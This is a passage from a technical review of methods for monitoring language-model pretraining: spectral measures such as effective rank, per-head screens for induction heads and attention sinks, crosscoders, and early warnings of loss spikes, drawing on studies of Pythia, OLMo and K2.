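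This is a serious problem for any alarm with a fixed threshold. If the eigenvalues of a 768-unit layer follow k^(−α) exactly, where α is the decay exponent, the participation ratio is 93 when α is 0.8 and 32 when α is 1. An alarm calibrated at 50 on one kind of run would stay silent throughout another, or sound from the start, even though both models predicted text equally well. Liu and colleagues had to rescale each architecture's exponents to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them.

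A threshold should therefore come from runs with the same batch size, optimizer and architecture, or from the earlier part of the same run. Even such a threshold may be unreliable, because developers often raise the batch size during a large run, which could shift the spectrum without changing what the model can do. Liu and colleagues saw collapse, expansion and compression most clearly at intermediate batch sizes. Very small and very large batches often gave a curve that moved in only one direction or hardly moved, so a screen designed to trigger when expansion ends could go the whole run without triggering.

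### A forecast from the tail of the spectrum

Liu and colleagues also used the dependence on batch size to predict which runs would need more tokens to reach the target loss. Early in training, they measured the decay exponent over a window of middle-ranking eigenvalues, such as the 100th to the 200th. Within an architecture, runs with a steeper tail needed more tokens, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones.

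The paper explains this with a solvable model in which the network learns strong directions before weak ones. If two runs have learned the strong directions equally well, the one with the flatter tail has learned the weak ones better, so it has less left to learn. The forecast covers efficiency but not when a particular ability will appear.

The correlations come from few runs per architecture. There were up to six batch sizes for the 12-layer models and four for the larger ones, and four runs fall into perfect order by chance once in 24 times. The result also depends on where and when the analyst looks:

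- The correlation typically peaked about 20 percent of the way through training. In three architectures it was strongly negative before that, so an earlier measurement would have ranked the batch sizes in reverse.
- In three others it declined to about 0.5 after the peak.
- In the 36-layer models only the deepest layer gave a consistently positive correlation. Earlier layers gave weak or contradictory ones.
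- The window moved to higher ranks in deeper models, according to a rule that Liu and colleagues fixed by experience.

The loss at the same early checkpoint is the obvious alternative predictor. Liu and colleagues used early validation loss to select learning rates, but they do not report how well it would have ranked the batch sizes. Without that comparison, we don't know how much the spectrum adds to the forecast.

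### Three transitions in OLMo-2

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of six people watching 8.3 hours of films and television series. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the scanner signal from the model's activations on written descriptions of the scenes, then tested it on held-out scenes. They call the accuracy of these predictions brain-encoding accuracy. Their main models were OLMo-2 7B, LLM-jp (trained on Japanese and English) and an earlier OLMo model.

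They report three transitions in all of these models:

| Tokens seen | Brain-encoding accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | Rises sharply | Rises sharply |
| 10 to 300 billion | Falls | Stalls |
| Over 300 billion | Rises slightly | Rises sharply |

Nakagi and colleagues attribute the early rise in benchmark accuracy to models starting to follow the instructions. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that had only learned to reply with one of the permitted letters would get some right.

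When compared directly, activations from OLMo-2 checkpoints were highly correlated within a period and less correlated between periods. The intrinsic dimension rose and fell with brain-encoding accuracy until about 300 billion tokens, after which the two diverged. Intrinsic dimension differs from effective rank because it depends on distances between neighboring points. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbor is about 2^(1/d) times the distance to the k-th, which is 7 percent more in ten dimensions and 3.5 percent more in twenty. A thin curved sheet can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension even if it bends through hundreds of directions and has a high effective rank.

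The date of 300 billion tokens for the last transition is uncertain because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. In OLMo-2, Nakagi and colleagues used checkpoints at steps 55,000, 65,000 and 72,000 (302 billion tokens), and then none until step 150,000. The spacing increases elevenfold where they place the transition, and activations 78,000 steps apart should be less alike than activations 7,000 steps apart even if the model changes at a constant rate. The other two models have the same gap, which could also explain why the date agrees so well across models. Nakagi and colleagues also concentrated on the layers that changed most from one checkpoint to the next, though they found similar patterns in the surrounding layers.

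One control supports the three periods. The English-centered models did not go through them when processing Japanese, although the checkpoints were the same, so uneven checkpoint spacing alone cannot explain that difference.

### Comparing the dates

Pythia processed about 2.1 million tokens per step and OLMo-2 7B about 4.2 million, so the dates can be set side by side in both units:

| Change | Model | Steps | Tokens |
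|---|---|---|---|
| Paths enter the trained region | Pythia 1.4B | 256 to 512 | 0.5 to 1.1 billion |
| Effective rank collapses | Pythia | Within the first 2,000 | Within the first 4 billion |
| Brain-encoding and benchmark accuracy rise | OLMo-2 7B | 240 to 2,400 | 1 to 10 billion |
| Brain-encoding accuracy falls, benchmarks stall | OLMo-2 7B | 2,400 to 72,000 | 10 to 300 billion |
| Benchmark accuracy rises again | OLMo-2 7B | After 72,000 | Over 300 billion |

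The studies all report a large change in the first few billion tokens, but they do not establish that it is the same change. The three groups measured different things, and the OLMo-2 series has only four checkpoints before 10 billion tokens. The changes also occur during or near learning-rate warm-up, which could produce rough agreement between models that have little else in common.

The boundary in Pythia 1.4B came before copying appeared, although Song and colleagues liken it to the formation of induction heads. In the Pythia runs that Howe examined, copying was absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, which puts the boundary between 1 and 743 steps earlier. The boundary could be an early warning of copying, but one case is no evidence that they are connected.

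The findings agree less later in training. Pythia's run covers 300 billion tokens, so it ends where the last OLMo-2 transition begins, but Li and colleagues found compression and the rise in factual accuracy well within the Pythia runs. If this compression and the last OLMo-2 transition are the same change, it doesn't happen after a fixed number of tokens. The intrinsic dimension of OLMo-2 rises and then falls, as the effective rank does after its initial collapse. However, the phases of effective rank have no stated boundaries, so nobody can check whether the turning points match.

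### Effective rank as a guide to performance

When the effective rank changes, it would be useful to know whether the model has become better or worse. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data. They mainly measured the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token. Because this matrix is made of weights, the results apply only indirectly to activations.

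Kulkarni and colleagues found that better models usually had a higher effective rank, but models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving performance. Lower weight decay reduced the rank, with mixed effects on performance. The researchers conclude that such measures mainly reflect training settings, and recommend comparing them only between models trained in the same way.

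They found the same limits in the last layer's activations, where effective rank varied little across settings and did not account for differences in performance. This seems to conflict with the effect of batch size reported in *Spectral Lens*, but the two studies used different summary statistics, tokens and model sizes. Effective rank can stay almost constant while the slope of the spectrum changes within a narrow window.

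Kulkarni and colleagues also compared whole training runs, which is closer to what a screen does. The loss of Pythia's 14-million-parameter model gets worse near the end of training, and its output matrix loses rank sharply at the same time. Other researchers had attributed the worsening loss to the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model of the same size under matching conditions, and neither problem appeared. With a smaller batch and less data, the OLMo model's rank gradually fell very low, but its loss did not get worse. Low rank alone therefore doesn't cause the deterioration. A sudden drop in rank may be more informative than a low rank, as Kulkarni and colleagues suggest, but the evidence so far includes only one model whose loss got worse.

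### Finding out which features changed

An analyst can investigate what a model learned at a flagged boundary by looking for units whose activations depend on the answer to a test question, but this requires a test with known answers. Nakagi and colleagues did this in OLMo-2 and found that largely the same units responded to two exam-style tests, while a nearly unrelated set responded to a test of everyday common sense.

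A crosscoder is a way to compare two checkpoints without labels. It is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of features shared between them. A feature here is a pattern that is active on some tokens and silent on most, such as "inside a quotation" or "this name occurred earlier". For a given token, let a₁ and a₂ be the activation vectors at the earlier and later checkpoints. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths f from both, and then reconstructs each vector from that list:

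f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

a₁ ≈ D₁f + c₁ and a₂ ≈ D₂f + c₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder learns the matrices E and D and the constants b and c from a large sample of text. Its training penalizes reconstruction errors. It also penalizes the total strength of the active features, so that the crosscoder explains each token with only a few of them.

Each feature has one strength per token but two directions, a column d₁ of D₁ and a column d₂ of D₂. If the earlier checkpoint doesn't use the feature, d₁ shrinks towards zero. The ratio

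|d₂|/(|d₁| + |d₂|)

is therefore near 1 for a feature that appeared between the checkpoints, near 0 for one that disappeared, and about one half for one that both use equally. If the lengths are similar but the directions differ, the model has kept the feature and moved it.

The dictionary also connects the features to the covariance. If features were active independently, each would contribute its variance times |d|² to the layer's total variance. For example, a feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens with strength 10 has a variance of about 1, so growing its direction from length 0 to length 1 adds about 1 to the total. An analyst can list the largest contributions to see whether a drop in effective rank came from one growing feature or from the loss of many small ones. Real features overlap, so the contributions will not add up exactly to the total.

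To check a flagged boundary, the analyst would take these steps:

1. Scale the activations of both checkpoints to the same average size, since otherwise general growth makes every feature look newer than it is.
2. Train the crosscoder on the same texts at both checkpoints, and pick out the features with ratios near 0 or 1.
3. Read the passages where each of these features is most active, and propose what it represents.
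4. Subtract the feature from the later checkpoint's activations and measure which predictions get worse.
5. Repeat the comparison for two checkpoints equally far apart with no boundary between them.

The comparison in step 5 matters because features come and go throughout training. Forty new features at a boundary mean little if an ordinary stretch of the same length produces thirty-five. The penalty can also make an existing feature look new. It discourages weak features, so the crosscoder may set d₁ to zero for a feature that the earlier checkpoint already used weakly. The analyst can test for this by refitting the earlier activations to the feature's strength without the penalty.

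A crosscoder needs checkpoints from both sides of the boundary, so it can explain an alarm only afterwards. For Pythia 1.4B, comparing the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 would show which features appeared as the paths entered the trained region. Deleting those features at step 1,000 would test whether the model's ability to copy depends on them.

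## Using one attention head's covariance to find a forming capability

A change in a few attention heads can be undetectable in the covariance of a whole layer. Copying in Pythia 1B, for example, depends mainly on three to six of its 128 heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) therefore measured each head separately, then checked whether the model depended on the heads that stood out.

### The three steps

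Suppose an analyst wants to know which attention heads learn to copy. The probe set is Xu's 2,000 copying sequences, in which B follows A and A appears again at the end.

1. At every checkpoint, record each head's output at the final A and compute its effective rank R across the 2,000 sequences. Then add up max(R − 1, 0) × Δ ln(tokens) over the checkpoints, and rank the heads by this sum.
2. Measure how much attention each head pays, from the final A, to the token that followed the earlier A. Divide this by the average attention it pays to other positions. Keep the heads for which this ratio, the selectivity, is at least 50.
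3. Disable the chosen heads together by setting their outputs to zero, and measure the model's accuracy at copying. Repeat this with the same number of random heads from the same layers, and with all the heads in those layers.

A head that does the same thing on every text outputs nearly the same vector each time. Xu doesn't subtract the mean vector, so such a head has an effective rank close to 1. A head that fetches B outputs a different vector for each B, so its effective rank rises. Summing over the logarithm of the token count gives every doubling of the training data equal weight.

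In a 256-token sequence, a selectivity of 50 means that about 16 percent of the head's attention goes to the right token. (The paper's formula divides by perfectly even attention, which would cap the ratio at 255. But it reports ratios in the tens of thousands, so the divisor must be the attention actually paid to other positions.)

### Why the largest change picks the wrong heads

A simpler ranking would use the spread, the highest effective rank a head reaches minus the lowest. The spread ignores the direction of the change, so in the Pythia models the top heads are first-layer heads that lose rank during training. An untrained first-layer head distributes its attention over the whole text, so its output is a different mixture of tokens for every sequence. Its effective rank starts near 60 and falls to between 2 and 30.

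Xu reports that the sum correctly demotes them, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Take two invented heads in a run with checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, both of which change at step 256:

| Head | Rank before | Rank after | Spread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsing | 60 | 10 | 50 | 384 |
| Learning | 2 | 30 | 28 | 189 |

The collapsing head comes first on both measures because the first 256 steps take up nearly half of the logarithmic axis. The learning head would come first only if the other head had collapsed within about five steps, or if the analyst started the sum later. Subtracting 1 from the rank makes almost no difference for a head whose rank starts at 60.

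The sum's reported advantage over the spread is also smaller than it looks. In a GPT-2 model with 144 heads, 29 of the top 30 heads ranked by the sum had a recognizable attention pattern, compared with 28 of the top 30 ranked by the spread. The top five heads had an average selectivity of 5,791 when ranked by the sum and 155 when ranked by the spread, but one head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for nearly all of that difference.

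### Six runs of a small model

Xu trained six 51-million-parameter models, each with 8 layers of 16 heads and a different seed. The training data were children's stories, plus some texts that state a secret code word and later prompt the model for it. All six models learned to retrieve the word.

In the first run, four first-layer heads stood out. Their effective rank rose from about 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000. Xu then disabled heads at step 4,000:

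| Heads disabled | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The four chosen heads | 0.15 |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 0.85 |
| A random set from the same layer | 0.83 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.13 |

The paper's summary of this experiment gives the fall as about 0.96 to 0.20, which doesn't match the detailed results but supports the same conclusion. The model needed these four heads for the task but hardly needed the other twelve. The four heads also put 14 to 27 percent of their attention on the earlier code word, as expected of a retrieval mechanism.

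This is good evidence that a large rise in effective rank can locate heads that matter. It is weaker evidence for the procedure as stated, because Xu chose the heads by their spread and not by the sum. Xu also describes the selection as label-free, but it required knowing the task, since every input was a retrieval problem, the recording came from the position where the answer was due, and the time window was the one in which accuracy rose.

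The second run shows that ranking heads by effective rank can miss important ones. The ranking selected four heads in the last two layers, and disabling them reduced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, while disabling random heads from those layers had almost no effect. But disabling the four first-layer heads from the first run reduced accuracy to 0.25, so they mattered at least as much, even though the ranking did not select them in the second run.

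The signal also gave no advance warning. At step 400, accuracy had already reached 5 percent while the four heads were still near their lowest rank. The rank and the accuracy then rose together.

### When induction heads and attention sinks form

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu applied the procedure to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at a nominal ten checkpoints per model (eight for OLMoE). The study also tracked attention sinks, the heads that fix on the first token. The table gives the tokens at which each model first reached three milestones:

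| Model | About two thirds of the final induction heads | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion (2% of training) | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion (0.3%) | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 41 billion (0.8%) | 20 billion | 419 billion |

The percentages depend on the length of each run, which differs seventeenfold between Pythia and OLMoE, and on which checkpoints Xu chose. Pythia's 2 percent corresponds to step 3,000, the first checkpoint in the series after step 512. In a separate check of noise levels, Xu measured the same model at step 1,000 and found a head with an induction selectivity of 125, so at least one induction head had formed within the first 0.7 percent of training.

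Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, both trained on a web-text collection called DCLM, sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads, measured in tokens. That ratio compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads have become sinks. In OLMoE, about nine heads were already sinks at 20 billion tokens, the checkpoint where the induction heads first appear. The first sinks may therefore form no later than the induction heads, although sinks clearly spread through the network later.

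In Pythia, both kinds of head first appear at 6 billion tokens, so we can't tell from Xu's checkpoints which came first. In the two Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, sinks emerged along with massive activations at around step 1,000, which falls between Xu's checkpoints. Sinks also depend on the amount of training data. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports almost none in models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens, but they kept increasing in a model trained on 5 billion.

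Sinks eventually make up most of the heads, so late in training, a screen using a statistic that responds to any kind of specialization will mostly detect sinks. The model will have learned to copy long before then.

### The early heads are not the final heads

Xu also compared the heads that passed the induction screen when copying first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the one early head stayed and two more joined it. In the other two models, strong heads stopped passing the screen. The selectivity of OLMoE's two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. By contrast, no head that became a sink ever stopped being one.

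A head that loses the copying pattern may still contribute to copying. One of the OLMoE heads that lost it began to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a step in the copying mechanism. Disabling this head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, although the induction screen no longer detected it. The three Pythia heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 10 points when copying first appeared but had no effect at the end of training.

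Other researchers have found similar turnover. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". The models learned this by step 2,000. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer carried the information at first, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier was the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already reported that the heads involved in other tasks change during training in a smaller Pythia model. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe one way this can happen, in which many heads start as induction heads and later encode the task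 that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

The same induction heads can persist over short periods of training. Xu found the same five in the GPT-2 model before and after further training on a second collection of web text. But that training covered only about half a billion tokens, and the model was already well trained.

Monitoring single heads can produce false alarms, because a head's effective rank can fall when another head takes over its function, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed. A list of important heads from one checkpoint also goes out of date as training continues.

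### Is the signal raised before formation?

Xu claims that effective rank is elevated "at or before" the moment of formation, meaning the first checkpoint at which a head's selectivity passes the threshold. The claim covers all ten heads in the three final induction circuits. Xu gives full figures for one of them, Pythia 1B's strongest induction head:

| Step | Effective rank | Induction selectivity |
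|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 143,000 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

In this head, the rank rose before the head became selective. The rank was high by step 256, and the head still wasn't selective at step 512, so the lead was at least 256 steps. Xu describes the lead as roughly twelvefold in tokens, from step 256 to step 3,000. But if this was the head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, the lead was at most about fourfold.

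The early rise is harder to interpret. At step 256, the head attended less to the correct token than to an average one, and its rank then halved before the copying pattern appeared. The early rise could be a first stage of learning to copy, or it could reflect something else the head did temporarily. An alarm set at a rank of 20 would have gone off at step 256, stopped by step 512 and gone off again by step 3,000.

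Interpreting the rise requires knowing how many of the other 125 heads, those outside the final circuit, also had a high rank at step 256, which Xu doesn't report. The number could be large, because in the sink heads that Xu plotted, one per model, the rank rose two to four checkpoints before the head became a sink. Pythia 1B ends with about 74 sinks and three induction heads. If all of these heads gave the same early signal, only about one signal in 26 would come from a future induction head.

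The ten heads are also the ones still in the circuit at the end of training. Xu did look at heads that later dropped out, and found that their rank rose and fell with their selectivity. This supports a link between the two measures, but not the use of rank as an early warning.

For most of the heads, ten checkpoints are too few to show whether the rank rose before the head became selective or at the same time. Suppose a head becomes selective at step 600 and its rank rises only at step 2,900. Both changes first show up at step 3,000, so this would count as a success under the claim, even though the rank rose 2,300 steps after the head became selective. Xu writes that the rank rose at least one checkpoint earlier than selectivity in all ten heads, but nobody could have observed this in at least one of OLMoE's four final heads, which was already selective at the first saved checkpoint.

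Xu also sets no threshold for "elevated", which is a problem because a head can have a high rank before training. A first-layer head that starts at a rank of 60 is elevated from the first checkpoint, so it would satisfy the claim regardless of what it learned later or when. This objection doesn't apply to Pythia's strongest induction head, which started near 2. The starting ranks for OLMo and OLMoE are unknown because their released checkpoints begin too late in training to show them.

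*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) handles a similar question more carefully. It tracks a head's attention pattern and how strongly its attention matrix can temporarily amplify a signal, and dates each change to the point where it is half complete. It also set a 90 percent success criterion in advance. In 202 of 213 sink heads, the attention pattern formed before or together with the change in amplification. "Before or together" has the same weakness as "at or before", but the dating rule and the count are explicit. The attention pattern tended to come first, so the more complex amplification measure would have given no extra warning.

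### What the covariance adds to a pattern screen

The pattern screen doesn't need the first step. It can test every head at a single checkpoint, and this is how Xu found the induction heads in the three larger models:

| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy before | After | After disabling random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
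| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The starting accuracies are so low that small differences mean little. OLMo's 1 percent is 20 correct answers out of 2,000. Results can also vary widely between random sets of heads. When Xu disabled a random set of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 4 to 36 percent, and eight further random sets gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28 percent. Xu found no explanation, and recommends testing at least five random sets whenever the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

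In Pythia 410M, using the covariance to narrow the search first would have missed most of the induction heads. The screen found 11, and disabling all of them eliminated copying. Only three of the 11 were among the top 30 of 384 heads by effective rank, compared with about one expected by chance. Disabling the top six heads by effective rank reduced accuracy only from 3.7 to 2.1 percent.

Xu accepts that the signal indicates specialization in general and that the screen makes it specific. Even the general claim needs a comparison with low-ranking heads. Xu reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialized work in three models of different sizes. But each count covered only the top 21 percent of heads by rank, and 81 to 93 percent of those had a recognizable pattern, so the result could hardly have fallen far outside that range. Without the same count for low-ranking heads,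 the result doesn't show how much the ranking helps.

For induction heads, an even simpler predictor exists. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the number of tokens at which they start to form:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, this gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. The formula was fitted to 35 models that include Pythia 1B, so this isn't an independent test, but it needs no measurements from the run at all. A covariance alarm for copying should at least improve on it.

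The covariance could be more useful for abilities without a known attention pattern. Of the 80 top-ranked heads in Pythia 410M, 15 matched none of Xu's six patterns, and an analyst might investigate those first. Pattern screens also become less reliable for more complex tasks. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested four multi-step tasks, with ten random sets of heads for each comparison, and found that different models relied on different attention patterns for the same task. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the previous token did the most damage on three of the four tasks. A signal that doesn't assume a pattern could help with such tasks, although the analyst must still choose inputs that require the ability.

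An analyst could test the early signal directly on the ten Pythia 410M runs that Yao and colleagues studied. The analyst would set a threshold for effective rank using five runs, apply it at step 256 to all 384 heads in each of the other five, and count how many flagged heads are induction heads by step 1,000. The same count for heads below the threshold would show whether the signal identifies future induction heads or just heads that are changing.

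## Warning of loss spikes and other training failures

A loss spike is visible as it happens, so a monitor for training failures has to predict it. How early a warning can come, and whether activations can provide it, depend on the type of failure.

### How a run fails

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention. Two tokens whose scores differ by 1 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If training doubles the length of all queries and keys, the difference becomes 4 and the shares become 0.98 and 0.02, so the head attends almost entirely to one token. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that links such concentrated attention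 to unstable training. The variance of the queries and keys across inputs would quadruple, so a screen that records them should show the growth before the loss does. A screen on the residual stream could miss this growth, which may occur entirely in the weights that produce the queries and keys. Huang and colleagues note that the scores themselves are hard to monitor because FlashAttention, the usual program for computing attention, never stores the full table of scores.

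The optimizer can also cause a spike by itself. Adam divides the averaged gradient by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient g²:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

As gradients shrink, v shrinks too, and the effective step size η/√v grows. Once the steps are too large for the curvature, the gradients start to grow again. But v still mostly reflects the old, small gradients, so it can keep falling while the steps overshoot further. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a single variable with constant curvature 1, so the shape of the loss can't explain the spikes. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the theoretical limit for η/√v is 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38, and the loss spiked each time the ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

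When the valley is too steep for the step size, activations on a fixed input should swing back and forth more and more widely from one step to the next. Their variance across inputs need not change. The swings would be visible only in records taken at nearly every step, and they might not last long. With β₂ = 0.999, the effective step size takes at least 1,390 steps to double, but with 0.95, a common setting for language models, it can double in 27. Bai and colleagues propose watching the curvature in the direction of the gradient instead, and report that it predicts spikes more accurately than the largest curvature in any direction.

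Random rounding errors are harmless because they largely cancel, but biased errors accumulate. Over n steps, the effect of a bias grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random errors grows only as √n, so a bias one hundredth the size of the random errors overtakes them after 10,000 steps. If the bias always pushes the weights in the same few directions, those directions come to dominate the weight updates. But the activations on a probe set depend on the weights as a whole, so they should change noticeably only after a lot of error has accumulated.

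The fourth kind of failure occurs in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a score, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and picks the experts with the highest ones. The router saturates when nearly all the probability goes to one expert. This can happen even if every expert receives the same number of tokens, because different tokens can favor different experts. Huang and colleagues measure saturation by the entropy H of the probabilities. For n experts with similar scores, their approximation amounts to

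H ≈ ln n − (variance of the scores across experts)/2.

Router entropy is therefore closely related to the variance of the router's scores across experts for one token, not across inputs. The scores grow if the router's weights grow or if the activations entering it vary more along the directions it uses. An activation screen could detect only the second cause.

### Spikes in two large open projects

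The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models has published unusually full records of its spikes. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained for 1.25 million steps. To count spikes, the team compared the loss at each step with its running median over the preceding 1 percent of the run:

z = (loss − running median)/(1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median distance of the loss from its running median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A z above 5 counts as a spike. In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training.

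*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same score to six newer models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Here a spike lasts from the first step with z above 5 until z has stayed below 2 for three steps. When a spike did damage, the team resumed training from a checkpoint and discarded the steps after that checkpoint, so the table separates spikes on the final path from those on discarded branches. A rollback is a return of more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

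| Model | Steps | Spikes on final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

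Only the smallest model had nearly all its spikes early, as K2-V2 did. It was also the only one whose learning rate fell during pretraining, and the team suspects that the constant learning rate caused spikes to continue in the others. An alarm calibrated on the later part of a run with a falling learning rate could therefore be badly wrong for a run with a constant learning rate.

The training data alone don't explain the spikes. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same batches in the same order, but one had 509 spikes and the other 105.

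The K2 Team also tested whether the gradient norm, the size of the gradient, can be used to predict loss spikes in the largest model. They estimated the chance that a spike begins at a given step, adjusting for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike and the last restart. When the logarithm of the gradient norm had been one standard deviation above normal over the previous ten steps, the odds that a spike would begin were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. A higher norm 11 to 100 steps beforehand had no measurable effect. The team doesn't treat even the ten-step signal as an independent warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike.

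The signal would also be too weak to act on. Phase 1 had 267 spikes in at least 210,000 steps, or at most about one every 790 steps. A rise of three standard deviations multiplies the odds of a spike at the next step by about 7, but the chance is still below 1 percent.

For live monitoring, the team used fixed limits on the loss instead of the running median. Every 30 minutes, a program checked for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2, and restarted the run if it found them. A looser test, with five steps and limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only notified the engineers. Such limits need resetting whenever the normal loss changes. Late in phase 1 the loss averaged 0.88, but after a change of training data it was still 1.01 at step 50,000 of phase 2, so almost any ten consecutive steps would have met the 0.97 condition.

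One episode suggests an earlier warning is possible in principle. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. The state saved at step 199,500 was evidently already prone to fail, at least 38 steps before the loss spiked. Comparing activations from that checkpoint with those from the successful replay at the same step would directly test an activation screen.

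A model can also get worse without a loss spike. During a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a general-knowledge benchmark and 15 on a mathematics benchmark, while its loss looked normal. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. By contrast, the two bad Pythia runs that Van der Wal and colleagues identified from their map of weight statistics had both loss spikes and low scores. A failure without a spike is a better reason to monitor something other than the loss, but nobody has reported what the 3.7B model's activations did when its scores fell.

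### A fault planted in the attention computation

In a more controlled test, Huang and colleagues deliberately damaged three training runs by making the backward pass of attention, which computes the gradients, less precise. The affected quantities kept two, one or no fractional bits, instead of the seven that bfloat16 normally stores. The model was a mixture-of-experts with 8 billion parameters, of which it used 1 billion per token, and 128 experts in each expert layer.

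The researchers compared the weights of the attention layers with the change in those weights over the preceding 500 steps. They used the effective rank and the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one. In the most damaged run at step 15,000, these measures stood at the following percentages of their values in an undamaged run:

| Measure | Weights | Change over 500 steps |
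|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 96% | 51% |
| Effective rank | 97% | 87% |

The average update size was 104 percent of normal, so it gave little warning. The loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a benchmark was still improving. The loss did not start rising until about step 19,000, some 4,000 steps later.

This is a substantial lead, but Huang and colleagues could see the departure only by comparing the damaged runs with an undamaged twin run, in which the effective rank of the updates grew at first and then levelled off. An operator with one large run has no twin to compare it with. The study also sets no alarm threshold, so its 4,000 steps measure the time from a visible difference to the upturn rather than the lead time of an alarm.

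The milder faults showed up more clearly in the product of the query and key weight matrices than in the separate matrices. Attention scores depend on these weights only through their product, so Huang and colleagues also measured how the updates changed it. At step 35,000, just before the loss turned upward in the run with one remaining bit, the effective rank of this change was 25.8 percent below normal, compared with 16.6 percent for the separate matrices. With two bits remaining, the figures were 9.9 and 3.5 percent. Huang and colleagues mark no upturn in the loss for that run, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch it might have interrupted training that would have succeeded.

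This fault barely changed router entropy, which differed from normal by less than 0.6 percent in the most damaged run at step 15,000. Entropy changed more in separate experiments that varied the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of a penalty for using experts unevenly. Without the penalty, higher learning rates made entropy fall earlier and further. Huang and colleagues report that it fell before global metrics worsened, but they don't say how many steps before. With the penalty, entropy in several runs fell during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered, which could have set off false alarms. At the highest learning rate, it stayed low.

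A fixed threshold on router entropy wouldn't carry over between models either. Among released models, average entropy was 94 percent of the maximum in GPT-OSS-120B but 49 percent in a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

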